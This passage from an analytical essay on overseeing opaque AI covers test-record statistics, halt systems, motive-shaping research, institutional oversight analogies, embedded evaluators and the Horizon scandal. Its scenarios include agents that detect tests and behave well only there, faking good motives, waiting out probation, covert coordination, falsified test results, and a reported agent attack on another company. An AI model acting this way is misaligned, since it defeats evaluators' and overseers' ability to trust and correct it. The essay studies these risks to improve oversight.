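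These precautions would have worked even if Claude had been trying to deceive everyone. The argument from strategic behaviour doesn't apply here, because a proof stays the same whether or not someone is checking it. The checkers examined every step of the proof that mathematicians wanted to rely on, whereas evaluators who test an agent observe it in some situations and have to guess what it will do in others.

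Human review would not necessarily have been better. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that nobody can stack equal spheres more tightly than greengrocers stack oranges. Xataka recounts that twelve referees worked on it for four years and were still only 99% sure. Hales then started a project to check the proof by computer, and it finished in 2014.

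ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who called the proof of the Riemann hypothesis "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understood it yet. Someone who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true doesn't need to understand the proof, but anyone who hopes to use its ideas on another problem has to wait until somebody works out what they are.

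The method succeeds because mathematicians could state their goal exactly, and because the answer could be checked completely with little effort. Some software has the same advantages. Drexler expects models to increasingly write programs along with proofs that the programs meet their specifications. The hotels could ask for a proof that their payment software never approves more than €200,000 of orders in a month, but not that it buys good towels at a sensible price, because nobody has written down exactly what that means.

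Other tasks have a clear goal, but it is hard to check whether the goal has been met. A drug company can aim to have more patients alive after five years, but testing whether a drug achieves this takes at least five years and puts patients at risk. Advice on how to run a country usually has neither a clear goal nor an easy check, because people disagree about the goal and can't rerun history to see whether different advice would have been better. An exact goal can also be the wrong one. Proving that the payment software respects its limit doesn't help if somebody typed in the wrong limit.

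### Relying on a record of results

Durán and Formanek defend trusting simulations that nobody can survey, a position they call computational reliabilism. They argue that a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They adapt the idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compared a reliable process to a good espresso machine. Unlike a lucky cup from a bad machine, a good cup from a reliable one makes it likely that tomorrow's cup will be good too, and the drinker doesn't have to know how the machine heats the water.

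She does need some reason to think it is reliable. Durán and Formanek describe four sources of evidence about simulations:

- Verification asks whether the program correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve, and validation asks whether its results match measurements of the world.
- Robustness analysis asks whether differently built models agree. Epidemiologists, for example, compared a model that represented the inhabitants of Italy individually with one that divided the population into geographical cells. Agreement between two such different models makes it less likely that a result comes from a quirk of one of them.
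- A history of successes and failures shows how similar simulations have done before.
- Expert knowledge also counts, but it is weak evidence by itself because one expert's judgement may be idiosyncratic.

Goldman's theory doesn't require people to justify their reliance on a reliable process, but Durán and Formanek expect a researcher to have reasons for trusting the methods she used to judge the simulation, and then perhaps reasons for trusting those reasons. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. It soon reached small programs that people understand well in the case of the Riemann proof, but it is longer and less secure for most AI systems.

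Their account also works less well for neural networks. Verification needs a specification to compare the program with. A developer can verify that the software multiplies the weights correctly, but usually has no equations for what the weights should compute. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence if both learned from the same data. An overseer therefore has to rely more on validation and past performance.

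Humphreys feared that machine learning would push people out of the centre of science. In the reconstruction of his argument in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026), scientists used to be able to translate what their instruments did into the terms of their own field, and then judge it by the field's standards. This is hard to do with a neural network, which may spread one feature over many neurons and use each neuron for many features. Psychiatrists, for example, once helped to choose which features of a brain scan a program should consider, such as the thickness of the cortex. A network can now construct its own features, and psychiatrists may be unable to tell what they mean.

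Ratti restates this fear as a loss of "epistemic control". He adapts the conditions of tracking and tracing to science. Tracking requires a scientific tool to respond to the standards of its field, and tracing requires that some scientist be able to follow how it works in the field's own terms. This kind of control comes in degrees, and Ratti argues that Humphreys overstated its loss.

How much a network's opacity hinders scientists depends on what they are trying to do. A cancer biologist who wants to explain how a tumour develops needs to know which molecules are involved and how they interact, and she can't read this off a large network. A colleague who wants to sort tumours into types can compare the network's classes with clinical and laboratory measurements, so its opacity hinders him much less.

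Ratti also points out that the network is only one part of the work. People define the problem, collect and clean the data, decide what counts as success and choose where to use the result. He mentions a common score for classifiers, called F-beta:

F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

Here P, the precision, is the share of the network's tumour diagnoses that are correct, and R, the recall, is the share of real tumours that it finds. The scientist chooses β, and a higher value gives more weight to recall. Suppose one network has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, and another has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.9. If the patients have 100 tumours in total, the first network finds 60 and raises about 7 false alarms, while the second finds 90 and raises 60. With β = 1 both score 0.72. With β = 2 the first scores 0.64 and the second 0.82, so the scientist would choose the second. She has made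 a decision that affects patients, about which mistake is worse, without looking inside either network.

This is real control, though it doesn't protect her from every kind of mistake. Ratti's example is a network that classifies scans using non-medical information accidentally left in the images. Selecting the data carefully can remove such clues only if people know or suspect they are there.

He also concedes that the tools influence the scientists. Because large networks are better at predicting than explaining, biologists who use them may focus more on prediction and less on mechanisms. Chin and colleagues count the ability to set goals as part of control. By that standard, a field that drops a question because its tools can't answer it has lost some control, even if it answers its remaining questions more reliably.

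### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose evaluators give a system 3,000 tasks, drawn at random and independently from those it will face in use, and it completes all of them without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 3/3000 = 0.1%

The evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the system fails at most about once in 1,000 tasks. If the true failure rate were higher, the system would have had less than a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. The evaluators don't need to know how the system works to reach this conclusion.

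At a failure rate of 0.1%, a million uses would still produce about 1,000 failures. The evaluators would need about three million trials without a failure to lower the limit to one in a million. A single failure in their 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

Limits on what the system can do make this result more useful. If the hotels' agent spends at most €5,000 on an order and wastes the money in at most one order in 1,000, it wastes at most €5 per order on average, which the director might accept. Even if the tests are worthless, the agent can't spend more than €200,000 in a month. Neither figure includes the cost of having no sheets for the guests, but limits like these are why people can reasonably use some systems they don't understand.

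The calculation assumes the trials are independent. If the evaluators wrote only 100 scenarios and reworded each of them 30 times, the system might treat all versions of a scenario alike. The evaluators would then effectively have 100 trials, and the limit would be about 3%.

It also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose 1% of the hotels' orders involve a supplier who changes the price halfway through the negotiation. The evaluators never thought of this, and the agent mishandles half of these orders. Its overall failure rate is then at least 0.5%, five times the supposed limit, and more tests of the old kind would never have revealed it. If the evaluators had tested 3,000 randomly chosen real orders, about 30 would have included a price change, and the agent would have mishandled about 15 of them. This is a good reason to keep checking random samples after a system goes into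 use, provided the first few failures are not disastrous.

The result is weaker still if the system, like the agent in the earlier example, detects 95% of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 150 clean trials are then evidence of how it behaves when it detects no test, and the upper limit on its failure rate in that case rises to about 2%, or 20,000 failures in a million uses. If it detects every test, the trials set no limit. The evaluators may not know which of these situations they are in, because they see the same number of clean trials in each.

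### Stopping a system without explaining it

An overseer who can't rule out failures may still be able to stop them early. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The system works even if no one can explain the model. An engineer who sees a job connecting to a computer unrelated to its task can order a halt first and investigate afterwards. If the job can resume later, she can reasonably halt it on suspicion alone.

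But a person or monitoring program has to notice that something is wrong and work out which job is responsible, which will often take much longer than 35 seconds. If an agent copies a confidential file in one minute and a person needs five minutes to read the alert and order a halt, the file has already been copied. If an agent has been falsifying test results for two weeks before anyone checks them, a faster switch would make no practical difference.

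Unusual connections and sudden spending are fairly easy to notice from outside, but a subtle flaw that an agent has deliberately written into a program may go unnoticed or look like an honest mistake. Stopping a model's output also does not recall a message it has already sent or undo changes it has made elsewhere. Limits on access can reduce this problem. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. Its frontier training now runs without a live internet connection.

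In Carey and Everitt's terms, the halt system helps with obedience but not with vigilance. It guarantees a quick response to an order, but people still have to find out when to give one.

### Shaping a system's motives

All these methods try to prevent harm whatever the system's aims. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith considers what happens if people give an AI options that could lead to catastrophe and rely on it to reject them. They can't safely test whether it will, because a genuine test would expose the world to the danger, and a failure might leave nobody able to try again. So they have to train and test the system in safe situations and hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones.

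Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that careful study of behaviour could achieve a great deal. Researchers can put an AI through an enormous number of situations at computer speed, change one detail at a time, and compare versions they trained differently. Psychologists can't do anything like this with people. He suspects it may not be very hard to reach the point where we would trust an AI of roughly human ability more than a person to reject an offer of world power.

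He illustrates the problem with an AI that can press a button to get more computing power, which would help with almost any task. Its trainers teach it not to press the button, but they can't test it with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They can leave fans of several other teams out of training, then check whether the AI still avoids pressing the button with those fans. If it does, and it isn't trying to mislead them, they have good reason to expect the same with Dolphins fans. The shift from safe to dangerous situations may be less similar to any shift they can test in advance, because the AI has real power only in the dangerous ones.

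Looking inside the system would help most if it might be faking good motives, which Carlsmith considers the hardest part of the problem. He doubts that behaviour alone would reveal such faking in a very capable AI, but evidence about how it reaches its decisions might. Looking inside would also help trainers judge work that is too complicated to assess by its results, and predict what the AI will do in situations unlike any they have tested.

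Some uses of such access would improve the tests. A clever AI may recognize that an opportunity to seize power is staged, but researchers who could alter its beliefs might convince it that the opportunity was real. Even a crude intervention, such as adding random noise to the weights, might reveal tendencies that the AI would otherwise hide. Neither method requires a complete explanation of the AI, which matters because Carlsmith thinks there may be limits to how well people can understand an AI.

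Penalising whatever a detection method finds could teach the AI to hide bad motives, just as it can teach the AI to hide cheating. Carlsmith thinks it is safer to use the method only after training, to check the finished system. Even then, trainers who keep changing their approach until a system passes the check may end up choosing one that hides its motives well.

Carlsmith also considers arrangements like Drexler's, in which opaque models work together through steps that people can read. He compares them to a corporation whose employees honestly record the reasons for its actions in memos, which would make the corporation easier to understand than any one employee's brain. The models might still coordinate in ways that the readable steps don't show. He also expects the arrangement to be less efficient, because models can probably do the same work faster if they don't have to put their reasoning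 into a form people can read.

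## The view that opacity is an ordinary problem of government

People have long run corporations too large for one person to understand in full, even when every employee writes honest memos. They also manage systems that produce no such records. The European Central Bank, for example, tries to hold inflation near 2% by changing interest rates. A rate change affects prices through the decisions of millions of borrowers, employers and shopkeepers, which nobody at the bank could list. Inflation in the euro area passed 10% in late 2022, and two years later it was close to 2% again. Economists still disagree about how much of the fall the bank caused.

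Some writers therefore think people already know how to direct systems they don't understand, such as markets and ministries. People do this routinely, with partial success, through institutions built for the purpose. If AI is a similar kind of system, its overseers may need a competent inspection agency more than a theory of neural networks.

### Markets and ministries as artificial intelligences

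Danzig (2022), in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, treats all three as members of one family. People invented each to process more information than one mind can hold, and each does so by reducing the world to a narrow kind of input and finding patterns in it. Markets take in prices, bureaucracies take in ticked boxes on forms, and neural networks take in numbers. The results are hard to trace, partly because so many inputs contribute and partly because a pattern doesn't come with an explanation. For example, newspapers often give conflicting explanations of why share prices moved the day before.

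Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, doesn't count this against markets. If people could predict what a market would do, they wouldn't need it, since a planner could work out the right price of wheat and announce it. He also observes that people tend to call a system intelligent only while they can't follow it, and call it "just computation" once they can.

He was writing in January 2022 and thought that machines could find correlations but not grasp causes or form abstract ideas. That view is hard to maintain about models that have since helped to prove famous conjectures. But the comparison is mostly about how people live with systems they can't follow, and machines have not become easier to follow as they have become more capable.

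### Subjects, users, partners and overseers

How much opacity matters, according to Danzig, depends on a person's role. He distinguishes four.

Subjects are the people a system sorts or judges, such as applicants for a driving licence. He thinks they resent the system's opacity less than its failure to understand them. Someone who reaches a company's automated phone menu doesn't care how it works if her problem is on it, and an explanation won't help her if it isn't. A system that understood her better would need more information about her, which would reduce her privacy somewhat and could be used to manipulate her. His view of opacity seems right for phone menus but less so for a refused borrower, who may need the bank's reasons to contest the refusal.

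Users choose to use a system for their own purposes, and its opacity hardly troubles them. Few drivers know, or want to know, how an automatic gearbox carries out a command. New systems make users anxious at first, but the anxiety mostly fades as the systems become familiar.

Partners have to combine a machine's output with factors the machine can't consider. Suppose an air defence system identifies an approaching aircraft as hostile. The officer in charge has to consider whether her country is at war and whether she has any option besides firing. She also needs to know how the machine tends to go wrong, and that its answer is only a probability. Danzig thinks partners should tolerate little opacity, which is one reason societies train pilots much more thoroughly than drivers. He doesn't assume that people have better judgement than machines, and notes that people have caused disasters by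 overruling machines that were right. He wants people and machines to decide together because they are likely to do better than either would alone, and because an attacker would have to fool both.

Overseers have to assess the risks of the whole system, so they can't avoid its complexity the way users can. In his words, "While trust is a prerequisite for use, distrust is an imperative for oversight." They have more time, expertise and information than anyone else, but not enough to remove the opacity. Programmers can in principle trace every step of ordinary software, yet they still miss security holes. Overseers also have to check the data that a system depends on. Before the financial crisis of 2008, for example, many risky mortgage bonds carried the highest credit rating, and a perfect understanding of the bond market would not have helped anyone who believed those ratings.

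The claim that people tolerate opacity is therefore strongest for users. Danzig does not extend it to overseers, and instead offers them methods that governments developed for supervising officials.

### The machine as a junior official

Engineers usually test a new machine against a specification, accept it, and afterwards check mainly for wear. Danzig argues that this procedure doesn't suit systems that change with experience and meet situations nobody foresaw. He would treat them more like junior officials. A ministry can't inspect a recruit's brain, so it trains and examines her, puts her on probation, reviews her files, and gives her more authority as her record grows, which it can later take away. Danzig thinks a machine's authority should be conditional too, and that its overseers should never stop assessing it.

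The hotels could manage their purchasing agent in this way. Suppose a failed order wastes all the money spent on it, and the finance director will accept an average loss of up to €10 an order. As with the evaluators' 3,000 tasks, n orders without a failure let her assume, with 95% confidence, a failure rate of at most about 3/n. She can then set the largest order she allows, L, so that

(3/n) × L = 10, or L = 10n/3

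After 300 orders without a failure, L is €1,000, and after 1,500 it is €5,000. If one of those 1,500 orders had failed, L would be about €3,200.

The formula assumes that large orders are no more likely to fail than small ones. Ministries know this is not always true of people, since a dishonest clerk may handle petty cash honestly while she waits for a payment worth stealing. They therefore check large payments separately, whoever signs them. An AI agent that knows it is on probation could wait in the same way.

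Danzig's main worry is pace. Armies and civil services developed their systems of supervision over decades or centuries, and he thinks there will not be that much time to do the same for AI. He says governments and companies are investing "tons" in developing and acquiring AI, "pounds" in training its users and "ounces" in training those who will regulate it. He also notes that regulation has often followed a disaster. The United States created the Securities and Exchange Commission after the stock market crash of 1929 and tightened its financial rules again after the crisis of 2008. People can learn this way only if they survive the first disaster and keep the power to respond, and Aguirre and Yampolskiy doubt that they would if the disaster involved a superintelligence.

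### The state's practice in managing ignorance

Eric Schliesser, the philosopher who wrote the Crooked Timber post on Humphreys's idea, regards managing opacity as part of the art of government. He starts from Rousseau's observation that a ruler cannot be everywhere at once and so needs officials. They count the population and record who owns which land, which makes the country easier for the ruler to understand. But the officials are hard to observe, so the state recruits specialists and sets up bodies to monitor and audit them, and these create more opacity. Schliesser argues that since the eighteenth century, governing well has partly meant managing ignorance well, including ignorance produced by government.

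His example is trading in emissions permits, which requires rules of ownership, measurements across the economy, and a method of converting tonnes of gas into credits. A trader can rely on a permit without knowing anything about the factory behind it, because the state has certified the permit. If someone disputes a certified fact, a court decides, slowly and at some expense. Schliesser thinks this role of the courts explains why judges have been so critical of mistakes that language models introduce into legal work. People check the results of other opaque processes partly through courts, so errors there do more damage.

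On this account, language models make an old problem worse rather than creating a new kind of problem. Suppose a benefits office has clerks who write down their reasons, and it replaces the clerks with a model that doesn't. The office loses a step that somebody could examine, and it will then reorganise the rest of its work around the model. Kenny Easwaran, in a comment on the Crooked Timber post, suggests that earlier computerisation had made such processes more transparent and that language models are reversing this. Schliesser replies that computerisation also created new opacity, for example in databases that almost nobody now knows how to preserve.

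He expects the state to respond with more institutions for monitoring and adjudication, though costs and political priorities limit how many it can support. The state may also lack people to staff these institutions, because workers who rely on language models can lose the skills needed to correct the models.

Schliesser concedes that failures will be harder to trace. After a plane crash, investigators read the flight recorders and reassemble the wreckage. If a language model contributes to an accident, they may find out which output did the damage but not which instruction or internal state produced it. He says that nothing like a flight recorder exists for these models. This is only partly true, since a company can log every message an agent reads or writes and every command it runs. Few ministries keep such a complete record of an official's work. But the log may not show why the agent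 acted as it did.

Investigators can still use another aviation practice he describes. If they cannot rule out that a part caused a crash, they may have reason enough to guard against its failure in future. Similarly, if nobody can rule out that a hidden instruction in a supplier's email caused an unexplained bad order, the hotels could start filtering the emails without waiting for proof.

Another commenter objects that a ruler can send an auditor to find out why a bureaucracy did something, while nobody knows how to do this for a language model. Schliesser is sympathetic to the objection but thinks auditing may improve.

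### Acting for someone who cannot watch

Economists and political scientists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal gives a task to an agent (anyone or anything that acts for another), who knows more about the work and may have different aims. Examples are a patient and her surgeon, or a voter and a minister. The difficulty arises when the principal can't fully see or judge what the agent does, and the agent may also have different aims or may lack the skill to pursue hers. She could tolerate a great deal of opacity if the agent were skilled and shared her aims, and she could correct an agent with any aims if she could see and judge everything it did.

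A principal may not know an agent's abilities and aims before she appoints it, which is why employers use examinations and probation. After appointing it, she may not know how it does the work, especially whether it takes shortcuts.

She can audit a sample of the work and penalise the shortcuts she finds. Suppose a contractor saves €1,000 each time he skips a safety check. An auditor examines a share p of his jobs, recognises a skipped check with probability d, and imposes a fine F. Skipping checks costs him more than it saves if

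p × d × F > 1,000

With a fine of €50,000 and an auditor who recognises every skipped check, auditing slightly more than 2% of the jobs is enough. If the work is so opaque that she recognises only one skipped check in five, she has to audit more than 10%. Opacity lowers d, the chance that an audit detects a skipped check, and the principal can make up for it with more audits or heavier fines. But if d is zero, no number of audits will help. It is doubtful that a fine could deter an AI model, but it can deter the company that built or used the model.

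The other devices depend less on catching the agent misbehaving. Disclosure rules require companies to publish their accounts in a standard form, so that investors can compare them. A company may object that competitors would copy its methods, or that applicants who knew its formula would game it. Sometimes this is true, but a company with something to hide would say the same. A regulator can often address this by examining the material in confidence or requiring the company to publish only part of it.

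A ministry can also divide powers. If one official orders goods, another confirms delivery and a third pays, an official who invents an invoice must recruit or fool the other two. Drexler applies the same idea with competing models.

The last device is to let people complain. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, a 1984 article by McCubbins and Schwartz, compares two ways a legislature can supervise government agencies. It can use "police patrols", checking a sample of decisions for violations, or "fire alarms", which let citizens and interest groups report a problem and trigger an inquiry. Fire alarms use knowledge that the legislature lacks, and they require little work from it until someone reports a problem. But they work only if the people affected can tell that something is wrong, and a borrower refused by mistake may receive the same letter from the bank as one refused for good reason.

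Economists have begun to adapt this theory to machine learning. Standard models of delegation assume that the agent can tell the principal exactly what rule it will follow. *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) drops that assumption, because a machine-learning model may have too many parameters for anyone to fully communicate its rule to the principal.

A regulator in this position can still choose what to check, and she should start where the company's interests differ most from the public's. A bank loses money when a borrower defaults, so it already has good reason to predict defaults accurately. But if it wrongly refuses a sound borrower, the bank loses only a little profit, while the borrower may lose a house. The regulator should therefore pay particular attention to wrongful refusals and to whether they fall more heavily on some groups. She could require the bank to lend to a small random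 sample of the people its model rejects, and count how many repay. She would learn a good deal about the model's mistakes without needing to know how it works.

### Whether machines face a double standard

If institutions cope with opaque people in these ways, it may be unfair to demand more of machines. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. An official who refuses a permit gives her reasons, but she cannot report what happened in her brain, and people are often wrong about what influenced them.

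The paper uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means explaining behaviour by attributing beliefs and aims. People normally justify their actions to one another this way. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that an algorithm's decisions need the same sort of justification, and that this is generally more useful than an account of its internal architecture. For example, someone refused a loan would learn that her debts were too high for her income, rather than which weights were largest.

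In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a double standard. They describe two kinds of situation in which people should demand more transparency from an algorithm than from a human, with consequences for automated transport in particular. In these situations, people may need an explanation that refers to the system's design as well as one that refers to its beliefs and aims. Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist because it "believed" she was a plastic bag. That explanation might satisfy someone who only wants to know whether the car meant to hit her. But engineers need to know what led the car to misclassify her so they can prevent it from happening again, especially since thousands of other cars may be running the same software.

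The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they have different tasks in mind. A tribunal reviewing a refusal can reasonably ask for the kind of reasons an official would give, as long as it has some evidence that these are the real reasons. An engineer or safety regulator often needs more than reasons. Some tasks also require more than reasons to explain human behavior. For example, a patient with a tremor wants her neurologist to examine her nerves, not just give an account of her beliefs and aims.

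In the article *Rational Opacity*, Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University agrees that opacity has always been part of government and says that AI replaces one form of it with another. But he thinks the replacement matters. People can question a flawed human judgement, appeal against it and, if they persist, get it overturned. An algorithm that makes millions of decisions a day can easily exceed the capacity of the bodies that hear appeals.

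This seems a better argument for strengthening appeals than for explaining networks. A claimant who can have an official decide her case from scratch may not need to know how the model decided it. But if a model decides a million claims a year and 2% of the claimants appeal, the state has to pay officials to hear 20,000 cases.

### Examiners inside the companies

Banks pose a similar problem for their regulators, because a large bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider does. Regulators respond by stationing examiners inside the largest banks. In October 2026 Anthropic adopted a version of this method. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

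CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff may share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. The Infobae article also reports a comparison with resident bank examiners, which Anthropic concedes is imperfect. One difference is that METR is there by invitation, while a bank cannot simply send its examiners away.

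METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. No other evaluator has such generous terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. This would address secrecy, but it can't supply explanations that Anthropic lacks. If a model cheats on a task and nobody knows why, METR can still find out whether anyone investigated and what the company did next.

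Redactions limited what the public could learn from an earlier arrangement. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR said so in the report and described which important evidence it could and could not discuss. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replies that this assessment was separate from the embedded evaluators. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the evidence would have shown competitors how to go faster.

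That may be a good reason, but readers still have a principal-agent problem of their own, because they rely on METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. They can ask whether METR has a financial interest in the company, how its earlier judgements have held up, and whether it admits uncertainty. METR did so here, reporting that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

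OpenAI followed in November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, each with a different task:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success at tasks.
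- Transluce is reviewing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the length of this work as six weeks.
- Goodfire is using interpretability to monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes some of the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. METR's assessment is narrower than the one it had proposed. thezvi welcomes the programme but points out that none of the four assessors has the task of checking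 whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. That would be a basic part of a bank examiner's job.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group. She says that the evaluators' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. She says that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, but that this is difficult if the company chooses the employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

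Making use of wider access would also take more people. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes an earlier investigation at OpenAI, after the company's AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July. Three outside researchers had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' reports were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". A later team could test its agents with planted incidents, as the hotels could test their critics, but that would also take time.

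## Where the comparison with human institutions holds and where it fails

The investigators at OpenAI had more material than they could read, and people who investigate ministries and companies often have the same problem. They usually make progress eventually, because institutions leave records, employ people who can talk, and act from motives that outsiders recognise. Danzig and Schliesser hope that similar methods will work on AI. That depends on which of these features AI systems share and on how well the methods work on institutions, which is easy to overestimate.

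### The Post Office and Horizon

Around September 1999, the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), chaired by Sir Wyn Williams, some Fujitsu employees already knew that the system could produce false figures. Bugs sometimes caused it to report a shortfall at a branch when no money was missing.

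The Post Office's Horizon system recorded every transaction and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should hold. If a branch held less, the Post Office made its manager pay the difference. According to the Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), a judgment on appeals by 42 people convicted of dishonesty, a manager could not dispute a figure within Horizon. She could only phone a helpline, and the Post Office would treat the sum as a debt anyway. She also could not start a new trading period until she had declared her accounts complete. Some managers paid with their own or borrowed money. Others falsified their accounts to hide a loss they could not explain or repay.

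Fujitsu had information that would have helped the accused branch managers. It kept logs of known errors and a record of every key that branch staff pressed. Its engineers could also change a branch's accounts without the manager's knowledge and make the changes look like the manager's own. The Post Office had a contractual right to everything Fujitsu knew about Horizon. But as far as the judges could tell, no defendant or court saw the error logs until branch managers sued the Post Office in the High Court.

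People at the Post Office wrote down some of their reasons for secrecy. In 2010, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug affecting about 40 branches. A note for the meeting warned that news of it might affect court cases in which managers were disputing Horizon's figures. That year a senior manager also warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any independent review in court, and would have to stop all its prosecutions if it seemed to doubt its own system. When lawyers for Seema Misra, a manager who later went to prison, asked for Horizon data, staff objected to the cost of getting it from Fujitsu.

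In England and Wales the Post Office brought the prosecutions itself. The inquiry estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people on the basis of Horizon evidence. Some went to prison, and others went bankrupt. The families of 13 people say that their relatives took their own lives because of shortfalls that did not exist, and the inquiry considers this a real possibility.

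Managers began to complain almost as soon as they started using Horizon. Computer Weekly's *Post Office Horizon scandal explained everything you need to know* describes an early dispute in which an expert found problems with the system, but the Post Office paid the manager to settle and made her sign a non-disclosure agreement. The magazine published a report on the complaints in 2009, and two Members of Parliament raised them with a minister. In 2012 the Post Office hired outside investigators, who concluded that Horizon could be flawed in some circumstances. When about 555 people took the Post Office to court, it still insisted that Horizon was reliable. In 2019 the judge, Mr Justice Fraser, found 25 bugs that could affect branch accounts, and evidence that 22 of them had lasting effects on those accounts.

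Correcting the convictions took longer. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry records that courts quashed the first six in December 2020 and another 39 in April 2021. The Court of Appeal upheld three in which the prosecution had not depended on Horizon. Hundreds more stood until May 2024, when an Act of Parliament quashed them after a television drama increased public pressure. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* reports that the government had paid more than £1.7 billion to 14,000 people by 30 September 2026. The police are still preparing their files, and Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* reports that they have interviewed 12 of the 15 suspects.

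Litigation forced most of the disclosure. The error logs came out in the High Court case. For the later appeals, the Post Office's lawyers reviewed millions of documents, and in November 2020 they disclosed a barrister's advice from 2013. It showed that a Fujitsu engineer who had vouched for Horizon in statements for prosecutions had known of at least two bugs. Documents still arrived slowly, even after the public inquiry gained the power to demand them in June 2021. Nearly three years later, a lawyer at an inquiry hearing called the Post Office's late disclosure a "constant theme" (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2024).

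Horizon was ordinary software whose makers could investigate its faults, yet about twenty years passed between the first complaints and the High Court's judgment. It was opaque to branch managers mainly because other people withheld information. The case therefore supports Schliesser's view that opacity is an old problem of government, but it gives little reassurance that governments solve it quickly.

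The convictions made the error harder to find. In its summary of the judgment, *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), the Court of Appeal observes that each successful prosecution seemed to confirm Horizon's reliability. The senior manager who warned against a review in 2010 had used the convictions as evidence that the system was reliable. But defendants who could not see the error logs were likely to lose whether or not Horizon was right, so their convictions were poor evidence that it was. An AI system's record of success has the same weakness if the people who judge its results depend on information from the system.

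### Records, and running a decision again

Fraser considered the record of keystrokes the best evidence of what had happened in a branch. He saw no sensible reason for the Post Office not to consult it when a manager disputed a shortfall. The Post Office had used less reliable summaries instead because getting the full data from Fujitsu took time and money.

An AI agent's log can be just as complete, and an investigator can also run a model's decision again, which nobody can do with an official's. Suppose a benefits office suspects that its model treats claimants with foreign surnames more harshly. If an official had refused a claim, a tribunal could ask whether the surname influenced her, but she might not know. With a model, the office can submit the same claim 1,000 times with a foreign surname and 1,000 times with a British one. Suppose the model refuses 19% of the first group and 12%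 of the second. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.19 × 0.81/1000 + 0.12 × 0.88/1000) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points

The actual difference of 7 points is more than four times as large, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The office has found a cause of the refusals without tracing any of the steps between the surname and the decision.

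Rerunning a claim works only if the office has kept the claim and still has the same version of the model with the same settings. Companies often replace their models, so the model that refused a claim may no longer be available when the claimant appeals a year later. Storing a copy of the weights is cheap, and a law could require it. A rerun can still mislead if the model detects that it is a test, or if the original decision depended on a website that has since changed.

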